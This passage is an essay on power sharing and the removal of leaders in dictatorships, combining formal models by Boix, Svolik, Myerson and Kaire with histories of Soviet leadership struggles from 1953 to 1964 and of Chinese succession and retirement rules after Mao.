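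Rulers have reason to fear this kind of sharing. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, shows that giving rivals real power can help them defend their agreed share but can also help them seize the rest. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defense ministry among three warring parties. The defense minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. A ruler who expects this may refuse to share and accept the risk of a revolt now, while he is stronger. A bargain can last only if his colleagues are strong enough to punish him for cheating and he believes they won't move against him as long as he keeps his word.

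### Contested and established dictatorships

In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler's share of power is fixed. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, had already examined how that share can grow. A dictator can use his office to take power from the ruling coalition, whose members may try to deter him by threatening a coup. The regime is a contested dictatorship as long as the coalition can credibly threaten to remove him, and an established dictatorship once he has taken so much power that it no longer can.

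A coalition of rival factions may fail to stop a dictator from taking more power, for the reasons Geddes and colleagues give. Even a united coalition may fail, because its members cannot see everything he does. If he puts his own man in charge of a garrison, they may not know whether he wants control of it or just a better commander. A coup is very dangerous, so they may not risk one over a single garrison when they only suspect him. But if he gets away with taking it, his next attempt is safer for him.

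With the numbers used above, a ruler who goes from 0.30 to 0.44 has gained a great deal, but his allies can still remove him if nearly all of them act. If he then goes from 0.44 to 0.46, they can't, and nobody in the coalition would know that this small step had put him beyond removal. This is probably the best argument for strict procedures in a ruling committee, because they make small violations visible while the members can still respond.

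Svolik uses the theory to explain why dictators' time in office varies so much. Contested dictators remain at risk from their allies, while established ones have mostly escaped that risk and can expect to rule for much longer.

### Power or expectations

Myerson explains the restraint on a ruler differently. Each courtier supports the ruler as long as he expects the others to, and deserts him if he expects them to desert. Either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on which one the courtiers expect. The economist Thomas Schelling called anything that draws people's expectations to the same outcome a focal point. It might be a tradition, a speech or a date in the calendar.

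A formal rule can work in this way without anyone to enforce it. Myerson argues that a leader may be afraid to break a constitution if his supporters would react as though he had cheated one of them. They are more likely to react this way if he has regularly declared his loyalty to the constitution, because breaking it would then shock them. A retirement age might work similarly. When a leader stays past it, all his colleagues see the violation, and each knows that the others have seen it. But if nobody objects, they all see that too, and the rule may do very little to restrain a leader the next time.

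Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations can be the main explanation for rebellions when the people involved are risking so much. They think rebellions depend on political facts, such as who holds how much power and what each side is offering. Their model supports this view because any set of facts leads to only one outcome, so shared expectations can't change the outcome.

However, the single answer depends on how the model treats failed rebels. They receive θ − r, so a large enough offer can make it worthwhile to join a rebellion that is certain to fail. Boix and Svolik give the example of an ally who would rather be second in command of a movement in exile than serve the present ruler for very little. If failed rebels could expect only prison, no offer would persuade an ally who thought he would be acting alone. Allies might then go on obeying a ruler who treated them all badly,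 because each expected the others to obey. Prison seems closer to the truth for senior members of a communist party, since few of them could hope to continue their careers in exile. Allies' expectations of one another therefore probably matter more than Boix and Svolik allow, though these expectations can't help allies who would be too weak to govern without the ruler even if they all rebelled.

If Myerson is right, a ruler can escape removal by making his colleagues doubt one another, without gaining any soldiers or money. Myerson describes how an established tyrant can spread suspicion until even the people who put him in power live in terror.

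Officials may also have good reasons to distrust one another that the ruler didn't create. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which any group can expel the remaining members if it has more power than they do, but nobody can make a binding promise not to expel someone else afterwards. If four officials have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones can expel the strongest because they have 12 between them. They are then safe from one another. If two of them expelled the third, the stronger of the pair would expel the weaker, so the weaker one won't agree to it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this case to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former security chief, soon after Stalin's death.

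If the group also has a leader with power of 20, the other four have 22 between them and could expel him together. But the official with 10 knows that the three below him would expel him next, so he refuses to join, and without him the other three are too weak to remove the leader. The leader stays, even though he has less than half of the total power and everybody can see that the other four could remove him.

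### Leaving it to somebody else

The political scientist José Kaire has given two reasons why powerful colleagues may fail to restrain a ruler. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022), Kaire argued that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares power widely. In a 2026 article in *Political Studies Review*, Kaire argued that even united elites may fail to act, because each would prefer somebody else to take the risk.

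Restraining a dictator makes all senior members of the regime safer, including those who did nothing to restrain him. But a member who confronts him may lose his post, his freedom or his life. If only one member is strong enough to act, he can't leave it to others, but if ten are, each can wait and hope that one of the other nine will do it. Economists call this free riding, and because of it a large group of powerful people may put up less resistance than a smaller and somewhat weaker one.

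This conflicts with an assumption in Boix and Svolik's model, where allies who stay loyal get nothing if the rebellion succeeds, so nobody can gain by waiting for others to act. Either assumption could be right in a particular case. A new leader who brings in his own followers may throw out everyone who hesitated, while one who takes over with a committee's support may need to keep most of its members.

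Kaire tested the argument on 2,515 observations from 1946 onwards, each covering one dictatorship in one year. Kaire examined successful and failed attempts by insiders to replace the leader while keeping the regime, and separated those led by the military from those led by party officials. If officers and officials free ride on each other, each group should act less often when the other is strong.

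The results fit this prediction. Military coup attempts were less common where the ruling party was stronger, and the model's estimate for the strongest parties was close to zero. Party-led attempts were also less common where the military was strong. Kaire then looked at how mechanized each army was. Armored forces are slow to deploy and hard to use in a city, so officers who depend on them find it harder to stage a coup, and party officials have less reason to wait for the officers to act. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanization, a typical difference between cases, was associated with a 12 percent higher likelihood of a party-led attempt.

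Kaire calls these findings preliminary and notes that distrust between factions could produce the same pattern. Party officials might hold back because they fear a strong army would side with the ruler, rather than because they hope it will remove him. The mechanization result is some evidence against this explanation, since armored units badly suited to a coup can still defend a dictator against one, but it doesn't rule it out. Kaire says later research will have to separate the two explanations.

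Coup attempts are also an imperfect measure of resistance within ruling parties. Officials who outvote their leader in the Politburo, or persuade him to retire on time, have restrained him without attempting a coup. A year with no attempt could mean everyone was waiting for somebody else to act, or that the leader was keeping his side of the bargain. Kaire's statistical model allows for members who are content with their leader, but it has to infer their contentment from the same record of coups and from other features of the regime, because nobody can observe what they were thinking.

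## Collective leadership in the Soviet Union after Stalin

Historians can get somewhat closer to what senior Soviet officials were thinking. Transcripts, notes of meetings, memoirs and letters from prison survive from three struggles in which members of the ruling committee, then called the Presidium, tried to get rid of a colleague. They removed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the political police, in 1953. They tried and failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev, the party's leader, in 1957, but succeeded in 1964.

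Collective leadership means rule by a small committee whose top leader needs his colleagues' consent. He may chair its meetings and speak for the country, but he can't dismiss a minister or change a major policy if most of the committee refuses. In his 1956 speech against Stalin, quoted in The New York Review of Books, Khrushchev said Stalin had "trampled on the Leninist principle of collective Party leadership."

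Some habits of collective leadership had returned before Stalin died. Boix and Svolik point out that his inner circle kept meeting without him between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. It met 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952, and it had fixed members, agendas and subcommittees, which Stalin had not bothered with. For a while after his death, collective leadership looked genuine. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), a study of power struggles after Stalin and Mao, recounts that Chinese officials asked a Soviet delegation in 1954 who their top leader was. The delegation answered "collective leadership," and the Chinese guessed that it must be Nikolai Bulganin, partly because he had an imposing build and often spoke first.

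### The arrest of Beria

Stalin's lieutenants divided up his powers on March 5, 1953, while he was dying. Georgy Malenkov became premier, which most people regarded as the top position. Beria ran the interior ministry, which included the political police. Khrushchev worked in the party's central office and did not become first secretary, the head of the party, until September. The lieutenants also replaced the large Presidium that Stalin had created the previous autumn with a smaller one, although this needed the approval of a party congress.

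Beria tried hard to please his colleagues. He released the wife of the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from prison, banned torture, and proposed to end restrictions on where Soviet citizens could live. According to Torigian, his colleagues mostly agreed with the reforms but worried that the reforms would make him popular. They already feared him because his ministry held files on what each of them had done under Stalin and could listen to their conversations. Khrushchev and Malenkov avoided talking at Malenkov's home, though it later turned out that nobody had been listening there.

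Khrushchev sounded out the Presidium's members one at a time. By his own account, he went to see Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, who began praising Beria so loudly that Khrushchev never mentioned the plan. Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old associates, asked who else was in favor and agreed to join when Khrushchev told him there was already a majority, though Kaganovich later denied having asked.

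The Presidium met in the Kremlin on June 26. Under the party's constitution, it could recommend that the Central Committee remove Beria. The Central Committee would then have needed a two-thirds majority to expel him, and he had a right to attend and answer the charges. The plotters did not dare follow this procedure, because they thought Beria would order his guards to arrest them as soon as anyone raised the subject. Instead, they asked a group of officers to wait nearby, including General Kirill Moskalenko and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War.

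Whether anybody voted to arrest Beria is unclear. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that he proposed asking the Central Committee to strip Beria of his posts, but that Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed a hidden button to summon the officers. Khrushchev told an adviser instead that he put the arrest to a vote and everyone raised their hands. Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, said he had agreed only to move Beria to the oil industry, and a draft of Malenkov's speech proposes that move. Zhukov recalled that some members seemed to think he was carrying out a military coup.

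The army continued to help after the arrest. The commander of the Moscow military district supported Beria, so Zhukov arranged an exercise in another city that the commander had to attend, and Moskalenko took over his command. Moskalenko then stationed two tank divisions in the capital. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards, and the army took Beria away. It later held him in a bunker where he could not reach his own forces.

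The Central Committee approved all this at a July meeting that the leaders did not let Beria attend. One member admitted that he had learned of the arrest only the day before. An eight-man special court that included Moskalenko, who had helped arrest Beria, then tried Beria, and he was executed. Molotov later conceded that the leaders "did not have time to figure things out, whether Beria was guilty."

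The plotters probably had a majority, but they doubted it would protect them from a man with his own troops. They still cared about appearances, and the officers acted only because civilian leaders had asked them to. In 1954 the leadership put the political police under a new committee, the KGB, because Kaganovich and others thought the party could control a committee more closely than a ministry.

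### The vote that failed in 1957

Khrushchev soon began to weaken his remaining colleagues. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and Molotov lost the foreign ministry in 1956. Between March 1953 and February 1956, Khrushchev also replaced 45 of the 84 first secretaries who ran the republics and major regions. In May 1957 he criticized Molotov in front of writers and other intellectuals, many of whom did not even belong to the party. Kaganovich believed that this speech lost Khrushchev his majority in the Presidium.

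Khrushchev's opponents also complained about the KGB, whose head, Ivan Serov, had worked with Khrushchev in Ukraine. Shortly before the crisis, Bulganin, who was now premier, demanded to know why Serov had not told him about a minor matter. Serov answered that the rules required him to report to the Central Committee, which in practice meant that his reports went to Khrushchev first. Kaganovich complained that the KGB answered to one man when it should have answered to the whole Presidium. The opponents wanted a special committee to monitor the KGB and apparently hoped to replace Serov with Bulganin.

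When the Presidium met on June 18, seven of its eleven full members wanted to remove Khrushchev as first secretary. They were Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich, Bulganin, Voroshilov and two economic managers, Mikhail Pervukhin and Maksim Saburov. Saburov later changed sides.

Khrushchev's supporters demanded a full meeting of the Central Committee. The party's rules gave them a good case, since the Central Committee elected the leadership and the Presidium acted for it only between its meetings. But for decades the Presidium had made the decisions and the Central Committee had approved them. Nobody had ever used the Central Committee to overturn a Presidium majority. Even Khrushchev seems to have doubted that it could be done. In Serov's memoirs, Khrushchev tells Serov and Zhukov that the Presidium has the right to dismiss them, and they reply that they will give up their posts only to the Central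 Committee.

Mikoyan, who supported Khrushchev, thought the outcome depended on how the question reached the Central Committee. He expected its members to approve the decision, as they always had, if they heard that the Presidium had already made it, but they would have to choose for themselves if they heard that the Presidium was divided. Khrushchev therefore needed to keep the Presidium from making a final decision until the members could get to Moscow.

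Zhukov, then defense minister but not yet a full member of the Presidium, gave Khrushchev the time he needed. He told the meeting that the army would not support removing the leadership, and he used military planes to bring in Central Committee members from around the country. Fifteen to twenty members already in Moscow, mostly from the army and the security agencies, came to the Kremlin to demand a plenum. After the Presidium refused several times to let them in, Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev walked in anyway. Saburov remarked that officers had come today and tanks would come tomorrow.

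Besides Zhukov and Serov, Khrushchev had help from Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman to hold a lasting place in the Soviet leadership. Historians had mostly overlooked her part, but *She Saved Him* (2025), a reassessment of the crisis in *Europe-Asia Studies*, argues that she did much to start the rescue.

When the plenum opened, Zhukov read out documents from Stalin's Terror and accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people. According to Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), an interview with Torigian, Khrushchev had given Zhukov KGB files for this purpose. Khrushchev had signed death warrants too, and Kaganovich asked him about the ones in Ukraine. But Serov claimed in his memoirs that an official had told him the papers proving Khrushchev's role no longer existed.

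Historians disagree about when the outcome became certain. A Wilson Center introduction to the transcripts suggests that it was still in doubt when the plenum opened and became clear by the third day. Torigian thinks the majority had already lost when the plenum began. If the first view is right, the Central Committee's members had a real choice. Serov recalled that some of them refused to say yes or no when asked to sign the demand for a plenum, which suggests that they were mainly trying to work out who would win.

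The defeated leaders were officially called the "anti-party group." The main figures lost their places in the leadership, but unlike Beria they were not executed, and Molotov was still writing long letters of complaint to the Central Committee in the mid-1960s. Zhukov benefited only briefly. He had privately favored limiting Khrushchev's power, and during the crisis he suggested reprimanding Khrushchev but leaving him in office. Khrushchev had Zhukov removed in October 1957, and Zhukov did not resist.

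### The removal of Khrushchev in 1964

Khrushchev also became premier in 1958 and was soon ignoring the Presidium. According to Boris Ponomarev, a senior party official whose account appears in a CIA report (1964), the Presidium voted against giving Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, the title Hero of the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev gave it to him anyway. Khrushchev faced no consequences at the time. In August 1964 he quarreled with a colleague, Dmitry Polyansky, at a Presidium meeting and said he could not rely on him.

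The members put up with this for years. According to Torigian, Khrushchev's promise to bring younger people into the Presidium after his vacation finally moved them to act, because they took it to mean that he would replace some of them. When the Ukrainian party leader suggested simply holding a meeting to discuss the problem, Leonid Brezhnev almost screamed at him that whoever spoke first would be thrown out first. Brezhnev later burst into tears when he heard that Khrushchev might have discovered the plot.

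The plotters had learned from 1957. *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, a newspaper report from that week, says that most of the Central Committee's roughly 170 members were already in Moscow when the Presidium met on the evening of October 13. According to Time's *A Hard Day's Night*, which relies partly on hearsay, Khrushchev defended himself for three or four hours, lost a unanimous vote, and demanded a meeting of the Central Committee. In this account, Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, replied that its members were "assembled and waiting." Time also reported that the plotters had not summoned some of Khrushchev's known supporters.

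The Central Committee accepted his departure on October 14, officially because of his age and health. Brezhnev took over the party and Alexei Kosygin became premier, according to the Macau Daily Times' *1964 Khrushchev 'retires' as head of USSR*. Khrushchev survived his fall from power and later dictated his memoirs.

Vladimir Semichastny ran the KGB at the time, and Marshal Rodion Malinovsky ran the defense ministry. Torigian considers the KGB's role decisive. Its cooperation was certainly important, because a security chief loyal to Khrushchev could have warned him or arrested the plotters. The army seems to have been much less prominent than in 1953 or 1957.

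Of the three episodes, this one comes closest to an orderly removal by party bodies, since both committees met and reached the same decision. According to Time, Khrushchev had chosen seven of the other eleven members of the Presidium, yet they voted against him. Appointing colleagues evidently did not guarantee their loyalty once they thought he might dismiss them.

Torigian argues in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (2022) that Khrushchev's removal in 1964 was far from inevitable. The plotters thought they were taking a great risk, and Khrushchev could have taken steps to stop them. He apparently did not expect his colleagues to act, so for seven years the threat of removal did little to make him consult them.

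### Security for officials under Brezhnev

The threat of removal probably had more effect on Brezhnev, who had just helped oust Khrushchev. Khrushchev had made officials insecure. The party rules he introduced in 1961 required each regular election to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and the Presidium, and larger shares of lower committees. A list of charges that circulated after his fall accused him of sacking many officials and creating distrust within the party.

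Brezhnev offered officials job security instead. His slogan was "trust in cadres," the party's word for its staff, and a party congress dropped the compulsory turnover of officials in 1966. Under an unwritten but fairly clear agreement, an official who was loyal and reasonably competent could expect to keep his post, so he had little reason to join a plot against Brezhnev. In Boix and Svolik's model, this bargain made sense for both sides because it raised the benefit of staying loyal.

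But the bargain didn't protect people who might threaten Brezhnev. Over the years he removed or weakened many of his former allies, including Kosygin, Polyansky and Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB. He was more patient than Khrushchev and didn't attack them all at once, so they never had a common reason to act together.

The drawback of this arrangement became obvious as the leaders grew old. By the early 1980s, the average age of full members of the Politburo (as the Presidium was called again from 1966) was about 70. Brezhnev sometimes fell asleep in meetings. When Mikhail Gorbachev complained about this, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told him that the stability of the party, the country and even the world required everyone to support Brezhnev. By then the defense minister, the foreign minister and Andropov were making the main decisions and getting Brezhnev's approval.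 Three leaders in a row died in office: Brezhnev in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985.

Brezhnev's colleagues could have retired him, and they had a precedent for it. But a weak leader who left them alone was no danger to them, while a contest to replace him might have been. They also had no occasion to raise the subject, because there was no fixed date for his retirement. Colleagues who can remove a leader usually use that power to protect themselves, which may not help the country much if he is merely incapable.

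### Did votes or force decide?

The older reading of these events is that party bodies decided them by voting. Charles Bohlen, who had just left his post as American ambassador in Moscow, concluded in 1957 that collective leadership was real, and he saw no sign that anybody had used or threatened force. On this view, Khrushchev won because he had more support in the Central Committee, and he fell in 1964 because he had lost that support. The political scientist Robert Daniels called the mechanism a "circular flow of power." The leader promotes regional officials, who sit on the Central Committee and support him there in return.

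Torigian disagrees with almost all of this. He breaks the older reading into three testable claims: a contender wins by offering the best policies or rewards, a known group chooses the leader, and the army and police simply carry out the decision. He argues that personal prestige and compromising material mattered more than policy, that contenders fought over which body would decide, and that soldiers and policemen could choose whose orders to obey.

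His evidence on policy mostly shows that the rivals agreed more than they later admitted. Molotov, despite his reputation as a defender of Stalinism, chaired the commission that reviewed the most sensitive cases of Stalin's victims, and it stopped working for a long time after his removal. Khrushchev was publicly praising Stalin again by early 1957. Popularity and a willingness to compromise did not save Malenkov. Peasants liked his tax cuts so much that they called an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii," and his colleagues held this popularity against him.

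Torigian's best evidence that it mattered which party body decided is the 1957 dispute, which would have ended differently if the Presidium had had the last word. His evidence that force mattered is Beria's arrest in 1953 and Zhukov's warning in 1957. He describes Soviet elite politics as a "knife fight with weird rules." The rules still had some influence, since the winners tried to look lawful and the losers accepted defeat without leaving the party.

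Some of his own evidence supports the older reading. He accepts that Khrushchev gained support in the Central Committee by giving regional party leaders more control over budgets and staff. If Khrushchev had not spent four years appointing and pleasing these people, an emergency plenum might have been useless to him, whatever Zhukov did.

Reviewers have generally accepted that prestige and force mattered. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte, in *Stalin, Mao and turbulent transitions in authoritarian regimes* (Engelsberg Ideas), finds Torigian's account of the failure to build lasting rules convincing. Shih (2023), reviewing *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, agrees that scholars can't treat generals and police chiefs as ordinary politicians with one vote each, but says that Torigian's dismissal of institutions "goes too far." Torigian counts a rule as institutionalized only if it is clear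 and an impartial third party enforces it. Shih replies that people can make a rule credible by following it repeatedly, with no outside enforcer. Only a handful of people at the top of the party competed for power, and no county official tried to join in. Zhukov commanded the army but never sought the leadership, because the party's control over soldiers was so well established.

Shih is probably right about this, and Zhukov's quiet dismissal is good evidence for it. But the rules Shih describes kept outsiders and generals subordinate. They made the party a reliable tool for whoever led it and did much less to limit that leader. Torigian's doubts are mostly about the rules meant to bind the leader, and the evidence favors him on those.

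Wemheuer (2024), in another review of the book, questions how new the argument is and suspects that Torigian sometimes takes the statements of people in power struggles too literally. His examples are Chinese, but the concern also applies to the Soviet case. In 1957 Molotov insisted that he and his allies were not a faction because they had no political platform. The party banned factions, so he had an obvious reason to say this whether or not it was true. But Torigian also uses minutes and memoranda from before the crisis, in which the disagreements were mostly about how far and how fast to go.

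Boix and Svolik consider the Politburo a more effective check on the leader. They treat 1957 as an example of the early warning its procedures could give, since members saw Khrushchev acting alone, suspected that he would eliminate them next, and moved against him. Members chose sides based on the balance of power, how they expected to fare under each leader, and their wish to be on the winning side.

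This explains well why the majority acted, and Torigian would agree that they saw the danger correctly, but it explains less well why they lost. Boix and Svolik's model treats power as one quantity that a challenger can add up. The seven members who voted against Khrushchev had a majority in the Presidium, but that did not give them control of the army, the police files or the Central Committee. The Presidium was effective at alerting its members to the danger, but it could not enforce their decision.

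The relative importance of force and votes differed across the three episodes. Force mattered most in 1953. In 1957 Khrushchev had both Zhukov's protection and a friendly Central Committee, and he would probably have lost if he had lacked either. Votes mattered most in 1964, but only because the plotters had kept the police on their side and their plan secret.

### What the victors supplied

| | Khrushchev's side in 1957 | Khrushchev's opponents in 1964 |
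|---|---|---|
| Votes | A minority in the Presidium, then the support of the Central Committee | A reportedly unanimous Presidium, then the Central Committee |
| Force | Zhukov's refusal to let the army support a removal, and Serov's control of the KGB | The KGB's cooperation, with no clear sign that troops were needed |
| Information | Files on what their rivals had done in the Terror | Secrecy about the plot, and a prepared list of Khrushchev's failures |
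| Administrative work | Calling Central Committee members to Moscow and flying them in | Bringing Central Committee members to Moscow quietly and in time |

In both years the administrative work consisted of organizing a meeting, and neither side seems to have threatened to stop running the ministries or the regions. The losers in 1957 included the premier and experienced economic managers, so they ran at least as much of the government's daily work as the winners did, but this did not save them. However, both struggles ended within days, too soon for a refusal to work to have had much effect.

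## Term limits and retirement rules in China after Mao, Mexico and Tanzania

Brezhnev's colleagues let him grow old in office partly because no rule set a date for him to leave. Some other ruling parties have had such rules, which come in four main kinds.

A written term limit caps how long one person may hold an office. Tanzania's constitution, for example, allows a president two terms. An age custom, which the party may never publish, makes leaders retire at a certain age however long they have served. Under fixed rotation, an office changes hands at regular intervals and former holders cannot return. Mexico's presidents followed this rule for most of the twentieth century, each serving six years and then leaving for good. A succession procedure determines who takes over when the top post falls vacant. It need not set a date for the incumbent to leave, so a vice president who is next in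 line may wait days or decades.

If a leader has to go next year but nobody has agreed on who comes next, his colleagues may prefer keeping him to fighting over his job. Naming an heir without setting a date for the handover can be dangerous, because the heir may get tired of waiting. *Last Step to the Throne*, a study of rulers and their heirs, describes how an heir with power of his own makes the handover easier but may use that power to take over early. The political scientist John Herz called this dilemma the "crown prince problem" in 1952.

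*Countering Coups*, a study of succession rules in dictatorships, nevertheless finds that such rules protect dictators from coup attempts. Some senior figures can expect to gain more by waiting their turn than by plotting, and when they wait, others find it harder to organize a plot. An heir is presumably more patient if he knows how long he must wait, which is a good reason to combine a succession procedure with a fixed date for the leader's departure.

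### What a date can and cannot do

A leader can excuse most breaches of a power-sharing bargain, but nobody can dispute that he has stayed in office past the date he was due to leave. A fixed date is therefore a good focal point for his colleagues, because they all see the breach at once.

A fixed end date also puts the leader's departure on the agenda. The plotters of 1964 were afraid to be the first to raise it, but when a leader is due to leave at a party congress, nobody has to raise it, because the congress must fill his post anyway. If he wants to stay, he has to ask his colleagues for an exception.

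However, a leader who stays past his deadline can be removed only if others stop obeying him, and no independent court will back them. In *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, a study of Chinese leadership politics since 1978, Fewsmith (2021) argues that because China lacks such third-party enforcement, its leaders can push a rule aside whenever it becomes inconvenient.

A leader who controls the body that can change a term limit or retirement rule may not need to break it. He can have it changed before it forces him out, as Xi Jinping did in 2018 when China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. Because the vote follows the correct procedure, his colleagues have no breach to rally against.

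### How Hua Guofeng lost power

Mao Zedong died in September 1976 after choosing three successors in turn. According to *Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan 2003), the first, Liu Shaoqi, died in prison after Mao had Red Guards seize him. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing, allegedly after a failed attempt to take power. The third, Hua Guofeng, became heir simply because Mao named him.

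Hua soon moved against the Gang of Four, a group of radical leaders that included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. They were closely tied to the Cultural Revolution, the campaign from 1966 to 1976 in which Mao mobilized young radicals against much of the party's leadership. According to Shih's review of Torigian, Jiang and her ally Zhang Chunqiao had no plan to replace Hua. They expected to share power with him and thought their quarrels only kept his power in check. In October 1976, troops from the Central Guard Unit arrested all four on behalf of Hua and a group of party veterans. Like Beria's arrest, these arrests departed sharply from formal party procedures.

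Hua now headed the party, the government and the military, but he lost the premiership in 1980 and the party chairmanship in 1981, both to allies of Deng Xiaoping, a veteran whom Mao had twice purged. The usual explanation is that senior officials preferred Deng's economic reforms and, after Mao, wanted the more collective leadership that Deng promised.

Torigian rejected both parts of this explanation in his interview with Democracy Paradox. Most of the leadership, including Hua, agreed after the Cultural Revolution that the party had to change drastically. Deng portrayed Hua as an opponent of reform to strengthen his own claim to lead. Hua also took consultation more seriously than Deng did.

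In Torigian's view, Deng's main advantage was his record. He had led a joint operation by two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war, which gave him great standing with the military. Hua had joined the party much later and risen quickly during the Cultural Revolution, which the veterans hated. Deng also cared little for procedure. As part of his effort to remove Hua, he met dozens of people while Hua was abroad.

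Hua could have resisted harder, since the top posts bring considerable power in a communist party and prominent figures urged him to fight. Torigian believes Hua held back because he had seen decades of infighting damage the party and did not want more. Torigian also accepts that the leaders differed widely on how far and how fast to reform, so policy may have mattered somewhat more than his account suggests. But Hua's fall is good evidence that a leader could hold every top post and still lose to a rival with more prestige and better connections in the army.

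### Rules for everyone except Deng

On August 18, 1980, Deng told the Politburo that the party had made mistakes because it had concentrated too much power in the hands of one person or a few. He also told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that it was "feudal" for a leader to choose his own successor. Fewsmith thinks Deng was aiming this remark mainly at Hua, Mao's chosen successor, who was about to be demoted. But Deng also seems to have meant it, since he and Chen Yun, the party's most senior economic specialist, went on to push for term limits.

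China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. But power rests mainly with the party's general secretary and with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands the army, and neither post has ever had a term limit. A leader could therefore give up the presidency after ten years, as the constitution required, and go on running the country.

Rules took hold more firmly below the top leadership. Party congresses had seldom met on schedule under Mao, but from 1977 the party held one every five years, even after the crisis of 1989. Members of the Central Committee came to retire at 65, with few exceptions. The leadership controlled their careers and could make them retire, a form of third-party enforcement that the leaders, who had no superiors, did not face.

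Deng never became general secretary, premier or president. In 1982 the party listed him third on its new Standing Committee, behind General Secretary Hu Yaobang and the veteran marshal Ye Jianying, although he was more powerful than either. He chaired the Central Military Commission, and other veterans deferred to him. According to Torigian, the Standing Committee did not meet during this period because Deng did not want to give the other elders a chance to speak.

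The elders were revolutionary veterans who kept their influence whether or not they still held office. Deng had to accommodate the more conservative ones around Chen Yun. As a result, Premier Zhao Ziyang could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, then the most important economic agency, and Hu Yaobang could not control the party's own Propaganda Department. Fewsmith calls these arrangements balances rather than institutions because they shift whenever the issues change or somebody dies. Chen could slow Deng down but had neither the military support nor the ambition to replace him.

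Hu Yaobang was in an especially difficult position. Because the Standing Committee was not meeting, the Secretariat, which he ran, made many of the decisions. The elders complained that it was acting on its own and not consulting them enough, but without meetings it was hard for Hu to know whom he had to consult. This contributed to the elders forcing him to resign in January 1987.

Later that year, a secret Politburo resolution gave Deng, Chen and a third elder, Li Xiannian, the right to intervene in its decisions. They used it during the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Zhao, who had succeeded Hu as general secretary, opposed using force against the protesters. The elders removed him and overrode the Politburo to install Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai. Zhao later wrote that even as general secretary he had known little of what went on among the retired leaders.

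Fear of removal affected how general secretaries behaved in this period. Jiang had seen Hu and Zhao removed, so he moved cautiously and stayed close to the elders who supported him. He was so cautious about economic reform that Deng nearly replaced him too. The party could restrain its formal leader mainly because Deng was its real leader, and no rule limited how long Deng could hold that position.

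### The handovers of 2002 and 2012

Deng tried to keep later leaders from choosing their own successors. In 1992 he had Hu Jintao, then 49, put on the Standing Committee and marked out to follow Jiang ten years later. He wanted each generation of leaders to choose the generation after next. The party never made this a written rule, and the arrangement depended on Jiang's cooperation after Deng's death.

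The custom of age limits for top leaders came from Jiang. In 1997 the Politburo agreed that senior leaders should not start another term after reaching 70. Jiang, who was 71, got a one-time exception by promising to retire in 2002. The new rule forced out Qiao Shi, one of his main rivals. In 2002 Jiang forced out another rival, Li Ruihuan, by having the limit lowered so that a leader could start a new term at 67 but not at 68. In *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, Fewsmith and Nathan debate what such episodes mean, but neither disputes that Jiang used the age limits against his opponents.

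Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002, when he was 76. Nathan and Fewsmith emphasize different reasons, but in both explanations he had to leave because too many people knew that he was supposed to. Nathan thinks that Jiang's age and his earlier promise were the main reasons nobody seriously considered keeping him. Fewsmith emphasizes Deng's choice of Hu. When Qiao had to retire in 1997, he reportedly told senior party members that Deng had picked Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved it. After that, Jiang could hardly deny the decision. Fewsmith's source for this is a 2013 article in Vision Times, an overseas Chinese outlet, so the story is less certain than the rest.

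Jiang kept much of his power, though. Less than a month before the congress, the state news agency announced that the party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai, both his allies, would move to central posts. The congress then expanded the Standing Committee from seven members to nine, six of whom were Jiang's supporters by Fewsmith's count. Jiang also stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission until 2004, and the two vice chairmen he had promoted remained in place for years. Hu never managed to appoint vice chairmen of his own.

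In January 2003 Nathan predicted that the age rule would also make Jiang leave the military chairmanship, that Hu would take over that post in March, and that Jiang would then have no direct role in politics. But Jiang gave up only the job that the rule covered and kept the military chairmanship, which, as Nathan had noted, the 1997 agreement did not explicitly cover.

Hu tried to weaken Jiang's network in 2006 by having the party secretary of Shanghai arrested for corruption. But the party congress in 2007 put men loyal to Jiang in charge of the party's discipline inspectors, the police ministry and the committee that supervises the courts and police. Fewsmith argues that Hu then had no means of investigating more of Jiang's followers, and Hu was remarkably quiet during his second term.

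In 2012 Hu gave up the party leadership and the military chairmanship together, and he left the presidency the following March. He was the first Chinese leader to hand over all three posts on schedule. But the choice of new leaders did not depend on the rules alone. The Standing Committee shrank back to seven members, leaving out several Politburo members who were young enough to join, including two of Hu's protégés. At least three of the seven had risen through the network of Jiang, who had retired as general secretary ten years earlier.

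| Party leader | How he left the party's top post |
|---|---|
| Hua Guofeng, 1976–81 | Deng and other veterans pushed him out |
| Hu Yaobang, 1981–87 | The elders forced him to resign |
| Zhao Ziyang, 1987–89 | The elders removed him during the Tiananmen crisis |
| Jiang Zemin, 1989–2002 | He retired at a scheduled congress but kept the military chairmanship until 2004 |
| Hu Jintao, 2002–12 | He retired at a scheduled congress and gave up the military chairmanship too |

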